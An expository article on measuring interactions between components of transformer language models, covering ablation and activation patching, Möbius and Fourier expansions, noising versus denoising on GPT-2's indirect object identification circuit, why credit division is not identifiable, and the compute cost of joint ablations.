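# Measuring interactions between components of large models: what it costs and what can be identified

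## What it means for components of a model to interact

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks in terms of their internal parts. In one basic experiment, similar to a lesion study in neuroscience, a researcher disables one part of a trained network, runs the network again and records how much worse the output gets. Repeating this for every part ranks the parts by importance.

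When components are ranked by the effect of removing each one, their scores measure their shares of the work only if the effects add up. In large language models, they often don't. Two components may do the same job, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both severely damages performance. Or one component may depend on the output of another, so that once one is removed, removing the other does no further harm. In both cases the components interact, meaning that how much one matters depends on whether the other is present.

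Geneticists face the same problem with mutations, whose interactions they call epistasis. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) showed in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* that the definitions of epistasis used in different fields are versions of a single mathematical transform. Nearly all of that mathematics also applies to neural networks.

### Components, ablation and patching

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector called an embedding, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the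 sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

Each attention layer has several attention heads. Each head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens to the current token's stream, and adds its output independently of the other heads in that layer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks sit between the attention layers and process each position separately through a bank of simple units called neurons. At the end, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model assigns higher next-token probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

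A component is any internal unit that an experimenter can intervene on: an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, a learned feature, or an edge between two of these. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value. Zero ablation uses zero, which is arbitrary because later layers may rely on the component's average output. Mean ablation uses that average instead.

In most situations, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a more targeted replacement, which takes the new value from a second, contrasting prompt. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", one runs it on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations, and copies them one at a time into the Colosseum run. Patching a component has an effect only if the component carries the difference between the prompts. Noising puts corrupted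 values into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the clean values. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour.

The choice of replacement changes the quantity measured. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares joint zero ablation with activation patching at the same sites and reports a large gap between the two effects in all five instances tested.

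### Removal effects and the pair interaction

Let N be the set of all n components under study. The response function f(S) is the output score when the experimenter leaves the components in S intact and ablates all the others. The removal effect of a set is how far the score falls when that set alone goes missing from the otherwise intact model:

Δ(S) = f(N) − f(N without S)

The pair interaction compares a joint removal with the two single ones:

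I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

A positive value means that removing both components does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone. Equivalently, I(i,j) is the effect of removing i after j has been removed, minus the effect of removing i from the intact model.

Two toy models, each with two components, show what the sign of an interaction means. In the OR model, the output is 1 if at least one component is intact, so the components are redundant. In the AND model, the output is 1 only if both components are intact, as when they work in series.

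| Components left intact | f in the OR model | f in the AND model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

For OR, removing either component changes nothing, so Δ({1}) = Δ({2}) = 0. Removing both destroys the output, so Δ({1,2}) = 1 and I(1,2) = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. For AND, any removal destroys the output, so all three removal effects equal 1 and I(1,2) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Someone who ran only single ablations would conclude that neither OR component contributes to the output and that each AND component accounts for all of it.

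All this assumes a scale on which "no interaction" means "the effects add", and Poelwijk and colleagues stress, in the case of mutations, that this assumption has to be defended. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two heads each add 2 to the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one. On the logit scale, the heads do not interact. On the probability scale, the intact model gives the right answer 0.98, the model with one head removed gives it 0.88, and the model with both removed gives it 0.50. Removing either head alone lowers the probability by 0.10, while removing both lowers it by 0.48, an interaction of +0.28 that comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, partly because components contribute to it roughly additively.

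The definition extends to any number of components, called the order of the interaction. For a set K of k components,

I(K) = Σ over all subsets A of K of (−1)^(k − |A|) Δ(A)

where |A| is the number of components in A and Δ of the empty set is zero. For three components this is the triple removal effect, minus the three pair effects, plus the three single effects. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, apply the same alternating sum to a model's whole vector of logits, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply it to patching effects. The sum also runs backwards: the removal effect of any set equals the total of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, counting single effects as interactions of order one.

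Measuring interactions only between pairs can miss the whole effect. If three components are redundant, so that any one of them suffices, removing one or two has no effect. Every pair interaction is then zero, and the whole effect of removing all three appears in the third-order term, which is +1. The sign of an interaction also stops distinguishing redundant components from components in series once there are three. If three components are in series, so that all of them are needed, each of the seven possible removals has an effect of 1, and the third-order term is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1, the same as for redundancy.

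### Two ways to write down the whole response

A mask specifies which components are kept and which are ablated in one run. With n components there are 2^n masks, and f assigns a number to each. Two standard expansions write f as a sum of terms, one for each set of components.

The Möbius expansion builds the response up from the fully ablated model. In the form that Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, give, with m(T) for the Möbius coefficient of a set T,

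f(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of m(T)

m(T) = Σ over R ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) f(R)

A coefficient m(T) is the part of the response that appears only when every member of T is present. Kang and colleagues illustrate it with the words of a film review given to a sentiment classifier, "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each have a negative coefficient, but the pair has a strongly positive one.

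The Fourier expansion uses parity functions, which equal +1 or −1 according to whether an even or odd number of the components in T are present. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, who apply it to attention heads among other things, write it as

f(S) = Σ over all T of (−1)^|T ∩ S| F(T)

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ over all S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S)

Each Fourier coefficient F(T) draws on every mask, whereas m(T) uses only the masks that ablate everything outside T.

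For the two-component OR, the Möbius pair coefficient is f({1,2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The Fourier pair coefficient has the same signs and a factor of one quarter, which gives −1/4. The full set is:

| Set T | Response f(T) | Möbius m(T) | Fourier F(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | −1/4 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | −1/4 |
| {1,2} | 1 | −1 | −1/4 |

Adding up the Möbius column gives 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the response with both components present. Adding up the Fourier column after changing the signs of the two single-component terms gives the same number, 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1. Both expansions use four coefficients to describe four responses, and in general 2^n coefficients to describe 2^n responses. An expansion therefore compresses the responses only if most of its coefficients are close to zero, and a function can have many near-zero coefficients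 in one expansion and few in the other. The two-component AND, for example, has a single non-zero Möbius coefficient, m({1,2}) = 1, but four non-zero Fourier coefficients.

The OR model now has a pair interaction of +1 and a Möbius pair coefficient of −1, computed from the same four runs. The signs differ because the two numbers have different starting points. Starting from the intact model, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses. Starting from the fully ablated model, restoring either component already brings the output back, so the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the single gains. Heimersheim and Nanda note that noising one input of an OR gate at a time shows no effect, while denoising one at a time reveals the effect of both, and that the reverse is true for an AND gate. The signs reported in two papers on redundancy can't be compared without knowing which starting point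 each one uses.

With more than two components, the starting point also affects the size of the interaction. For three redundant components, the interaction of components 1 and 2 is 0 with the third intact, and their Möbius coefficient, which takes the third as ablated, is −1. The Fourier coefficient averages over both states of the third component. It equals −1/8, and multiplying by four to undo the normalisation gives −1/2, halfway between the other two values. All three are legitimate measures of how much 1 and 2 interact. Butler and colleagues list formulas for converting between such indices, including m(T) = (−2)^|T| times the sum of F over all sets containing T. They also list an "OR" interaction, which works out to exactly I(K) as defined above.

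### Why transformers are not additive

The residual stream is a sum, so the effects of removing components would add if the components worked side by side and everything after them were linear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a version of this for a single component and all the routes that bypass it. The interaction between the two is zero when the rest of the computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range. Otherwise, its size depends on how far the intervention moves each of them and how sharply the downstream function curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked 129 small transformers that a compiler, Tracr, had built from hand-written programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 10⁻⁵ for every component and input pair, largely because Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the stream, a cleaner separation than in trained models.

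Much of the curvature comes from later layers that apply a nonlinear function to the sum. For example, a neuron might output 0 until its input passes 1, and then output the excess over 1. If two earlier heads each add 1 to its input, the neuron outputs 1 when both are present and 0 if either is missing, as in the AND table. A neuron whose output levels off at 1 would give OR.

Attention adds its own nonlinearity. A head sets how much it draws from each earlier token with softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Two upstream heads that each raise one name's score by 2 points relative to another's therefore behave like the two heads in the probability example. Once one has shifted the attention toward that name, the other can shift it only a little further.

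Normalisation also makes components interact, though this is easier to overlook. Before the final logits, the model divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length, so every component's contribution depends on all the others. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, two heads each write 2 into the one that favours the right answer, and the rest of the model writes 3 into the other. After division by the length, the right answer scores 4/5 = 0.80. With one head removed it scores 2/√13 ≈ 0.55, and with both removed it scores 0. Removing both heads together therefore lowers the score by 0.80, while the drops from removing each head alone add up to 0.49. The difference is an interaction of +0.31, which arises without any later layer.

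Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the general form for a head in the last layer whose output reaches only the final stream. If c and c′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (c/c′ − 1) × original logit + (c/c′) × change in the head's direct effect

where the direct effect is what the head itself writes towards the right answer. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so c/c′ exceeds 1 and the first term boosts whatever remains. For one head of the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of tokens when the replacement came from unrelated text, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Some of what looks like one component compensating for another is thus a by-product of division, and how much depends on the type of ablation.

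Components in series can interact even when every step is linear. Suppose one head writes 1, a later head doubles what it receives from the first, and only the later head's output counts. Removing either head, or both, lowers the output by 2, so the interaction is 2 − (2 + 2) = −2. The effects don't add because removing the second head also cuts the only path from the first head to the output.

### The indirect object identification task

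*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard test case for these ideas. It studies GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on sentences that stop just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and its score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small has an average score of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

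Wang and colleagues patched backwards from the output and traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out the task. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and it keeps 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it is mean-ablated.

| Group | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
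| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Pass this on, turning the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering the score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little normally; take over when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had missed no name mover heads, they knocked out all three known ones at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues tentatively attributed this to dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network. Rushing and Nanda later found such self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though it is incomplete and varies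 a good deal from token to token.

Gong and colleagues measured the takeover directly in more recent work. When they ablated the three name movers, the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. This is the OR pattern in a real model, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that some of the eight hardly respond to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can receive the same score from any method that uses only a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so only a joint intervention can distinguish them.

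The AND pattern appears further upstream. The S-inhibition heads rely on information from the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired heads from the two groups, and all 36 pairs have a negative interaction.

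## Dividing a joint effect among components has no unique answer

Suppose a researcher has run the model under every mask and knows f(S) exactly. The natural summary gives each component a score for its share of the behaviour. If the components interact, no list of scores can be summed to reproduce the response under every mask, but infinitely many lists add up to the right total. The measurements don't determine which of these lists to use, so the researcher has to choose one by convention.

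### When single scores are enough

Single scores reproduce every response if some numbers a₁, …, aₙ satisfy, for every set S,

f(S) = f(∅) + Σ over i in S of a_i

Under this additive model, ablating a set lowers the output by the sum of its members' scores. Removing one component gives Δ({i}) = a_i, so the pair interaction is (a_i + a_j) − a_i − a_j = 0, and the alternating sums for larger sets cancel in the same way. Conversely, the removal effect of a set equals the total of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, so if every interaction of order two or more is zero, only the single effects remain, and a_i = Δ({i}) reproduces every response. Exact single scores therefore exist only when these interactions are all zero, and they are then unique because a component has the same effect whatever else is present.

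The two-component AND model cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions a₁ and a₂. Its response is 0 when only one component is intact, so a₁ and a₂ must both be 0, but its response is 1 when both are intact, so a₁ + a₂ must be 1.

One can ask for less, namely that the scores add up to the total effect f(N) − f(∅). That is a single equation in n unknowns. For AND, some obvious candidates are:

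| Way of scoring | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the intact model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Insertion into the fully ablated model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Any other split | a | 1 − a | 1 |

Measuring two components' effects by removing each in turn counts their joint effect twice, while inserting each on its own leaves the joint effect out. The double counting is well known in epidemiology, where the fractions of a disease attributable to each of several exposures can sum to more than 100% (*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*).

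Writing out the total for two components shows where the freedom comes from:

f({1,2}) − f(∅) = [f({1}) − f(∅)] + [f({2}) − f(∅)] + m({1,2})

The two brackets are the insertion scores. The Möbius coefficient m({1,2}) appears only when both components are present, and the four responses do not determine how to divide it between them. An analyst can assign a fraction λ of it to component 1 and 1 − λ to component 2, for any λ.

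### What selects one split

If one analyst sets λ = 0.2 and another sets λ = 0.9, they still agree on the outcome of all four runs. No further run can settle their disagreement, so the split is not identifiable. Averaging over more prompts estimates f(S) more precisely but does not constrain λ.

A reference distribution can determine how to divide the effect. Suppose component 2 is intact with probability p. In the AND model, restoring component 1 then raises the output by p on average. Setting p = 1 gives the removal score, p = 0 the insertion score and p = ½ the equal split. Unequal splits can also be interpreted as probabilities. If an experimenter restores the components one at a time, the whole gain in the AND model goes to the last one restored, so a procedure that restores component 1 last with probability a yields the split (a, 1 − a) on average.

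Axioms can also determine the division. The Shapley value, which averages over all orders equally, is the only rule that satisfies the four fairness axioms listed in *Shapley Sets* (2023). It gives the scores (½, ½) for both AND and OR, although the OR model still works after losing one component and the AND model doesn't. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) states more generally that the Shapley value evenly divides any response that is zero until every component is present.

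Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that score a model's input features, which use the same arithmetic as dividing an effect among components. They conclude that every such method makes assumptions, and that choosing between two conflicting explanations usually comes down to which axioms one prefers. Such conflicts are common; in a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

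### Noising and denoising differ by an interaction

The choice of λ also separates the two standard forms of activation patching. The argument comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero while the total effect is not, as in the AND model with insertion scores.

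Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat one attention head as the mediator and the switch from a corrupted to a clean prompt as the treatment. Where the head writes to the residual stream, the stream is the sum of the head's output h and everything that bypasses the head, r, which includes the other heads in the layer. All later computation depends on these two, so the final score is some function Y(r, h). With r′ and h′ for the values on the corrupted prompt, there are four possible runs:

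| | Head's output clean | Head's output corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | Y(r, h), the clean run | Y(r, h′), the noising run |
| Bypass corrupted | Y(r′, h), the denoising run | Y(r′, h′), the corrupted run |

Noising measures the loss from corrupting the head in the clean run, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising measures the gain from restoring the head in the corrupted run, the pure indirect effect (PIE):

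NIE = Y(r, h) − Y(r, h′)

PIE = Y(r′, h) − Y(r′, h′)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves an interaction term, INT:

NIE − PIE = Y(r, h) − Y(r, h′) − Y(r′, h) + Y(r′, h′) = INT

So NIE = PIE + INT. The same four-term expression appears in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* as the mediated interaction, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele introduced. Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" corresponds to PIE here, not NIE, because VanderWeele, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues after him, call that quantity pure.

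INT is the Möbius pair coefficient for a model with two components, the head and its bypass. It is +1 for AND and −1 for OR, the opposite sign to the pair interaction I. If PDE, the pure direct effect, is the gain from cleaning the bypass alone, Y(r, h′) − Y(r′, h′), then the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs is

Y(r, h) − Y(r′, h′) = PIE + PDE + INT

Noising assigns the head PIE + INT (λ = 1), while denoising assigns it only PIE (λ = 0). Both measurements are exact, but they measure different quantities, so neither can be used to check the other.

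A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how much noising and denoising can differ. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since the behaviour depends on each of them. Denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation contains the result of everything upstream, so restoring it is enough to recover the behaviour, while restoring the head leaves "Peace" corrupted.

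Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify edges. They search for a circuit once with each method. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, an edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and an edge that both find is additive. The two searches must be equally strict, or some additive edges will be labelled AND or OR.

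### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in real models. They ranked all attention heads by mean NIE and again by mean PIE, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
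| IOI | The names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than (complete a span of years) | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Unrelated names with no repetition (pABC) | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | pABC | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The correlation is higher when the two prompts are more similar, as expected, because INT shrinks when the switch barely changes the head or its bypass (the section on second-order gradients gives the formula). A one-word edit hardly tests whether the heads involved in subject-verb agreement work independently, so the 0.996 is weak evidence that they do.

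Researchers test circuit-discovery methods on compiled Tracr programs. Of the 129 programs, 99 had practically no interaction between components, and the other 30 had none at nearly half of the component-input pairs where patching changed the output. Good results on these programs are therefore poor evidence of how a method will perform on trained models in which noising and denoising disagree.

The figures for individual heads come from GPT-2 small, run on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs with the pABC corruption, and are in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

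| Head | Role | PIE (denoising) | INT | NIE (noising) | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | +0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
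| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9's clean output in the corrupted run raises the score more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in the clean run, which is called noising, lowers the score by about a ninth as much. For the name mover L9H6, both interventions raise the score, so a researcher who only ran noising would conclude that this head hurts the task.

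Ranking by noising moves down the heads that copy the name. The two name movers in the table fall, and the four backup heads that behave like name movers drop from ranks 4–12 under denoising (PIE) to ranks 15–128 under noising (NIE), though three of the four stay within the top 26, the size of the published circuit. Ranking by denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising places all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising places only L5H5 there, because the corrupted prompt contains no repetition for their mechanism to detect.

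Sampling error doesn't explain any of this. The 95% intervals for L9H9 are ±0.073 for PIE and ±0.037 for NIE, but the estimates are more than two points apart, so using more prompts would not close the gap. The noising ranking does depend on the corrupted prompt, however. L5H5 ranks second under pABC, but when the names are swapped instead, all four induction heads, including L5H5, fall outside the top 26.

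Even "restore this head in an ablated model" can describe very different experiments. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, selected ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small, mean-ablated nine of them and let L9H9 compute its output from the input it received. Compared with ablating all ten, this lowered the logit difference by 0.05. Denoising the same head raised it by 2.575. The two set-ups differ in several respects, but a large part of the gap probably comes from the S-inhibition heads. The denoising experiment inserted L9H9's output from a clean run, in which those heads had steered its attention to the right name, whereas in the mean-ablation experiment they were ablated.

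Analysts can avoid choosing between PIE and NIE by reporting INT alongside them. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue for this in medicine, where the interaction term is often treated as a nuisance, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend it for language models. Strongly negative INT values identify the name movers, and positive values with a PIE near zero identify the heads that detect the repetition. But INT combines a head's interactions with the entire rest of the model, so identifying the head's partner requires measuring interactions between specific components.

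### One signed number per pair can hide two effects

A pair interaction assigns the joint effect to the pair, which avoids splitting it arbitrarily between the two components. But the interaction can depend on the state of the other components, as in the earlier example with three redundant components, so reporting a single number requires choosing one state or averaging over several.

For example, a model might have three components and output 1 if at least two are intact. The last column shows the gain from restoring components 1 and 2 together, minus the sum of the gains from restoring each alone.

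| Component 3 | Neither | 1 only | 2 only | Both | Excess joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Components 1 and 2 are redundant when component 3 is intact and synergistic when it is ablated, meaning that they then achieve together what neither achieves alone. Their average interaction over the two states is 0, as is the Fourier pair coefficient, and both would also be 0 for two components that never interact.

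Aghilar and colleagues report the two extremes separately. For each pair of their ten heads, they computed the excess joint gain in all 256 states of the other eight. They call the largest positive value the pair's synergy and the size of the largest negative value its redundancy. The means over pairs with given roles were:

| Roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
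| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Induction and name mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

A single signed number would be enough for the first two rows. In the third, synergy and redundancy are almost equal, and a reader who saw only their difference of −0.002 might conclude that induction heads and name movers do not interact.

This evidence suggests cancellation but has some weaknesses. The 0.201 and 0.203 are averages over three pairs, so the synergy may come mostly from one pair and the redundancy from another. Each value is also a maximum over 256 states, which makes it sensitive to noise and rare states. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, synergy and redundancy were no longer balanced. Across 16 pairs of induction heads and name movers, synergy averaged 0.314 and redundancy averaged 0.124.

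Their theorem concerns a different failure. Its example is three-way XOR, where the output is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1. Knowing only two of the bits doesn't help predict the output, so the expected output stays at ½ until all three are known, then moves up or down by ½. The whole effect is third-order. Indices that keep the orders apart give every pair a score of 0. Indices that average over contexts give each pair ±¼, because they average the 0 that applies when the third bit is unknown with the ±½ that applies when it is known. The abstract presents this as a fundamental flaw of signed pair scores, but a remark after the theorem limits the claim to this example and to systems whose effects all lie at order three or above. XOR also contains no redundancy, so unlike the three-component example above, it can't show synergy and redundancy cancelling.

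### Does it matter once the question is fixed?

Researchers don't need one true division of credit. A researcher's particular question determines which runs to compare, and the answer is then unique. Sarpong and Commey take roughly this view, arguing that stating the axioms turns a dispute that no data could resolve into a modelling decision.

The reply is right when pruning removes a single head. Suppose an engineer must delete either L9H9 or L8H6 from GPT-2 small and wants to lose as little IOI performance as possible. The removal effect is the right quantity because one head will be missing from an otherwise intact model. Noising L9H9 reduces performance by 0.294, and noising L8H6 reduces it by 1.214. An engineer who followed the denoising ranking, which puts L9H9 first and L8H6 133rd, would delete L8H6 and lose an extra 0.92. (A deleted head outputs a constant, while noising inserts the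 head's value from another prompt, so the engineer should repeat the measurement with that constant.)

Scores measured in the intact model may no longer hold after a component is deleted. Corrupting L10H7 in the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, which makes it look like the best head to delete, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that corrupting it lowers the logit difference by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. They also mean-ablated early MLP blocks on the greater-than task. Ablating MLP2 reduces performance by 0.52 in the intact model, by about 0.73 if MLP1 is already gone, and by about 0.13 if MLP0 is. Adding the separate effects of ablating MLP1 and MLP2 gives an expected drop of 0.89, but ablating both causes a drop of 1.11.

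The question of which k heads can be removed with the smallest effect still has a definite answer, the set S of k heads with the smallest Δ(S). The reply therefore still holds, but finding this set requires joint ablations, because single-head scores are not guaranteed to identify it.

The reply doesn't help with questions about credit itself. The question of what percentage of the IOI behaviour is due to L9H9 doesn't specify an experiment. Noising and denoising give answers that differ by a factor of nearly nine, and nothing in the question favours either method.

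## Counting the candidate interactions and the model runs they need

Joint ablations answer questions that single ablations leave open, but there are far more of them to run. Among n components, the number of sets of size k is

C(n,k) = n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / k!

and each of these sets could have an interaction of order k. The number of subsets of all sizes is 2^n. Doubling n multiplies the pairs by about 4 and the triples by about 8, while adding a single component doubles the number of subsets.

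| Components | n | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2 × 10^43 |
| Heads of Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 178 million | 2 × 10^308 |
| Learned features at one layer | 16,384 | 134 million | 733 billion | 10^4,932 |
| Edges of GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 528 million | 5.7 trillion | 10^9,781 |
| Edges of CodeLlama-13B | 3,872,820 | 7.5 trillion | 10^19 | 10^1,165,835 |

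Learned features come from a dictionary, a second model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, with few active on any one token. A dictionary commonly has 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs, and some dictionaries have a million features. Zero-ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so if 100 features are active at a token, only the 4,950 pairs among them are worth testing there. When the results have to hold over a whole dataset, the count rises towards 134 million because different tokens activate different features.

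The number of edges depends on how one draws the graph. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, follow a common convention that treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. In GPT-2, a head preceded by l layers can read from the embedding and from 13 components (12 heads and an MLP) in each of those layers, so it has 3(1 + 13l) incoming edges. All the heads together have 31,320. The MLPs add 1,014 edges and the final output adds 157, for a total of 32,491. This total agrees with Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, where 1,158 edges make up 3.56% of the graph.

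Under another convention, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 2,041 edges between heads and other components in the same model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate copy at each token position and counts an average of about 593,000 edges on IOI prompts. The number of edge pairs for one model and one task therefore ranges from 2.1 million to 176 billion.

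### From masks to GPU time

Measuring a single interaction of order k takes 2^k runs per prompt, one for each subset of the k components. Different interactions share runs, so measuring all interactions up to order k among n components takes 1 + n + C(n,2) + … + C(n,k) runs per prompt. For all pairs of GPT-2's 144 heads, that is one intact run, 144 single ablations and 10,296 joint ablations, or 10,441 runs per prompt.

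Published run times allow a rough estimate of the price. Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC, an algorithm that ablates edges one at a time and drops those with little effect, on GPT-2 small with one H100 GPU. It took 18,783 seconds with 200 prompts. If ACDC tested each of the 32,491 edges once, each mask took about 0.58 seconds for the 200 prompts, or 3 milliseconds per prompt. Better code could be much faster, so the figures below are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They assume 200 prompts and $2 per GPU-hour.

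| Measurement on GPT-2 small | Masks | Time on one GPU | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, up to pairs | 10,441 | 1.7 hours | $3 |
| Heads, up to triples | 497,785 | 3.3 days | $160 |
| Heads, up to quadruples | 17.7 million | 118 days | $5,700 |
| Edges, up to pairs | 528 million | 9.7 years | $170,000 |
| Edges, up to triples | 5.7 trillion | 105,000 years | $1.8 billion |
| Every subset of 12 units | 4,096 | 39 minutes | $1 |
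| Every subset of 20 units | 1,048,576 | 7 days | $340 |
| Every subset of 30 units | 1.1 billion | 20 years | $345,000 |
| Every subset of 144 heads | 2 × 10^43 | 4 × 10^35 years | – |

The runs are independent, so a thousand GPUs could measure every pair of edges in under four days. Extra compute helps much less with measuring every subset, since a thousandfold increase lets researchers include only ten more units. Such exhaustive measurement is routine for 12 units (the section on whether a circuit is the only one describes such a study of 12 neurons), slow but feasible for 20, and impractical for most researchers at 30.

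Larger models need more masks and more computation per mask. Measuring all pairs of heads in Llama-3-8B requires 524,801 masks, which would take three and a half days at GPT-2's speed. Llama-3-8B does about 65 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-2, so the job would take about seven months on one GPU if run time grew in proportion.

Even ablating edges one at a time becomes too slow to be practical as models grow, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes exact patching of single edges only for GPT-2 and the small Qwen-2.5. Exact patching also doesn't always produce the best circuits. *MIB* measures the gap between circuit and full model, where 0 is best and random circuits score about 0.7. On IOI, exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where a gradient approximation scored 0.02. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done badly in Qwen-2.5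 because it was slow and so ran on fewer examples, or because the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

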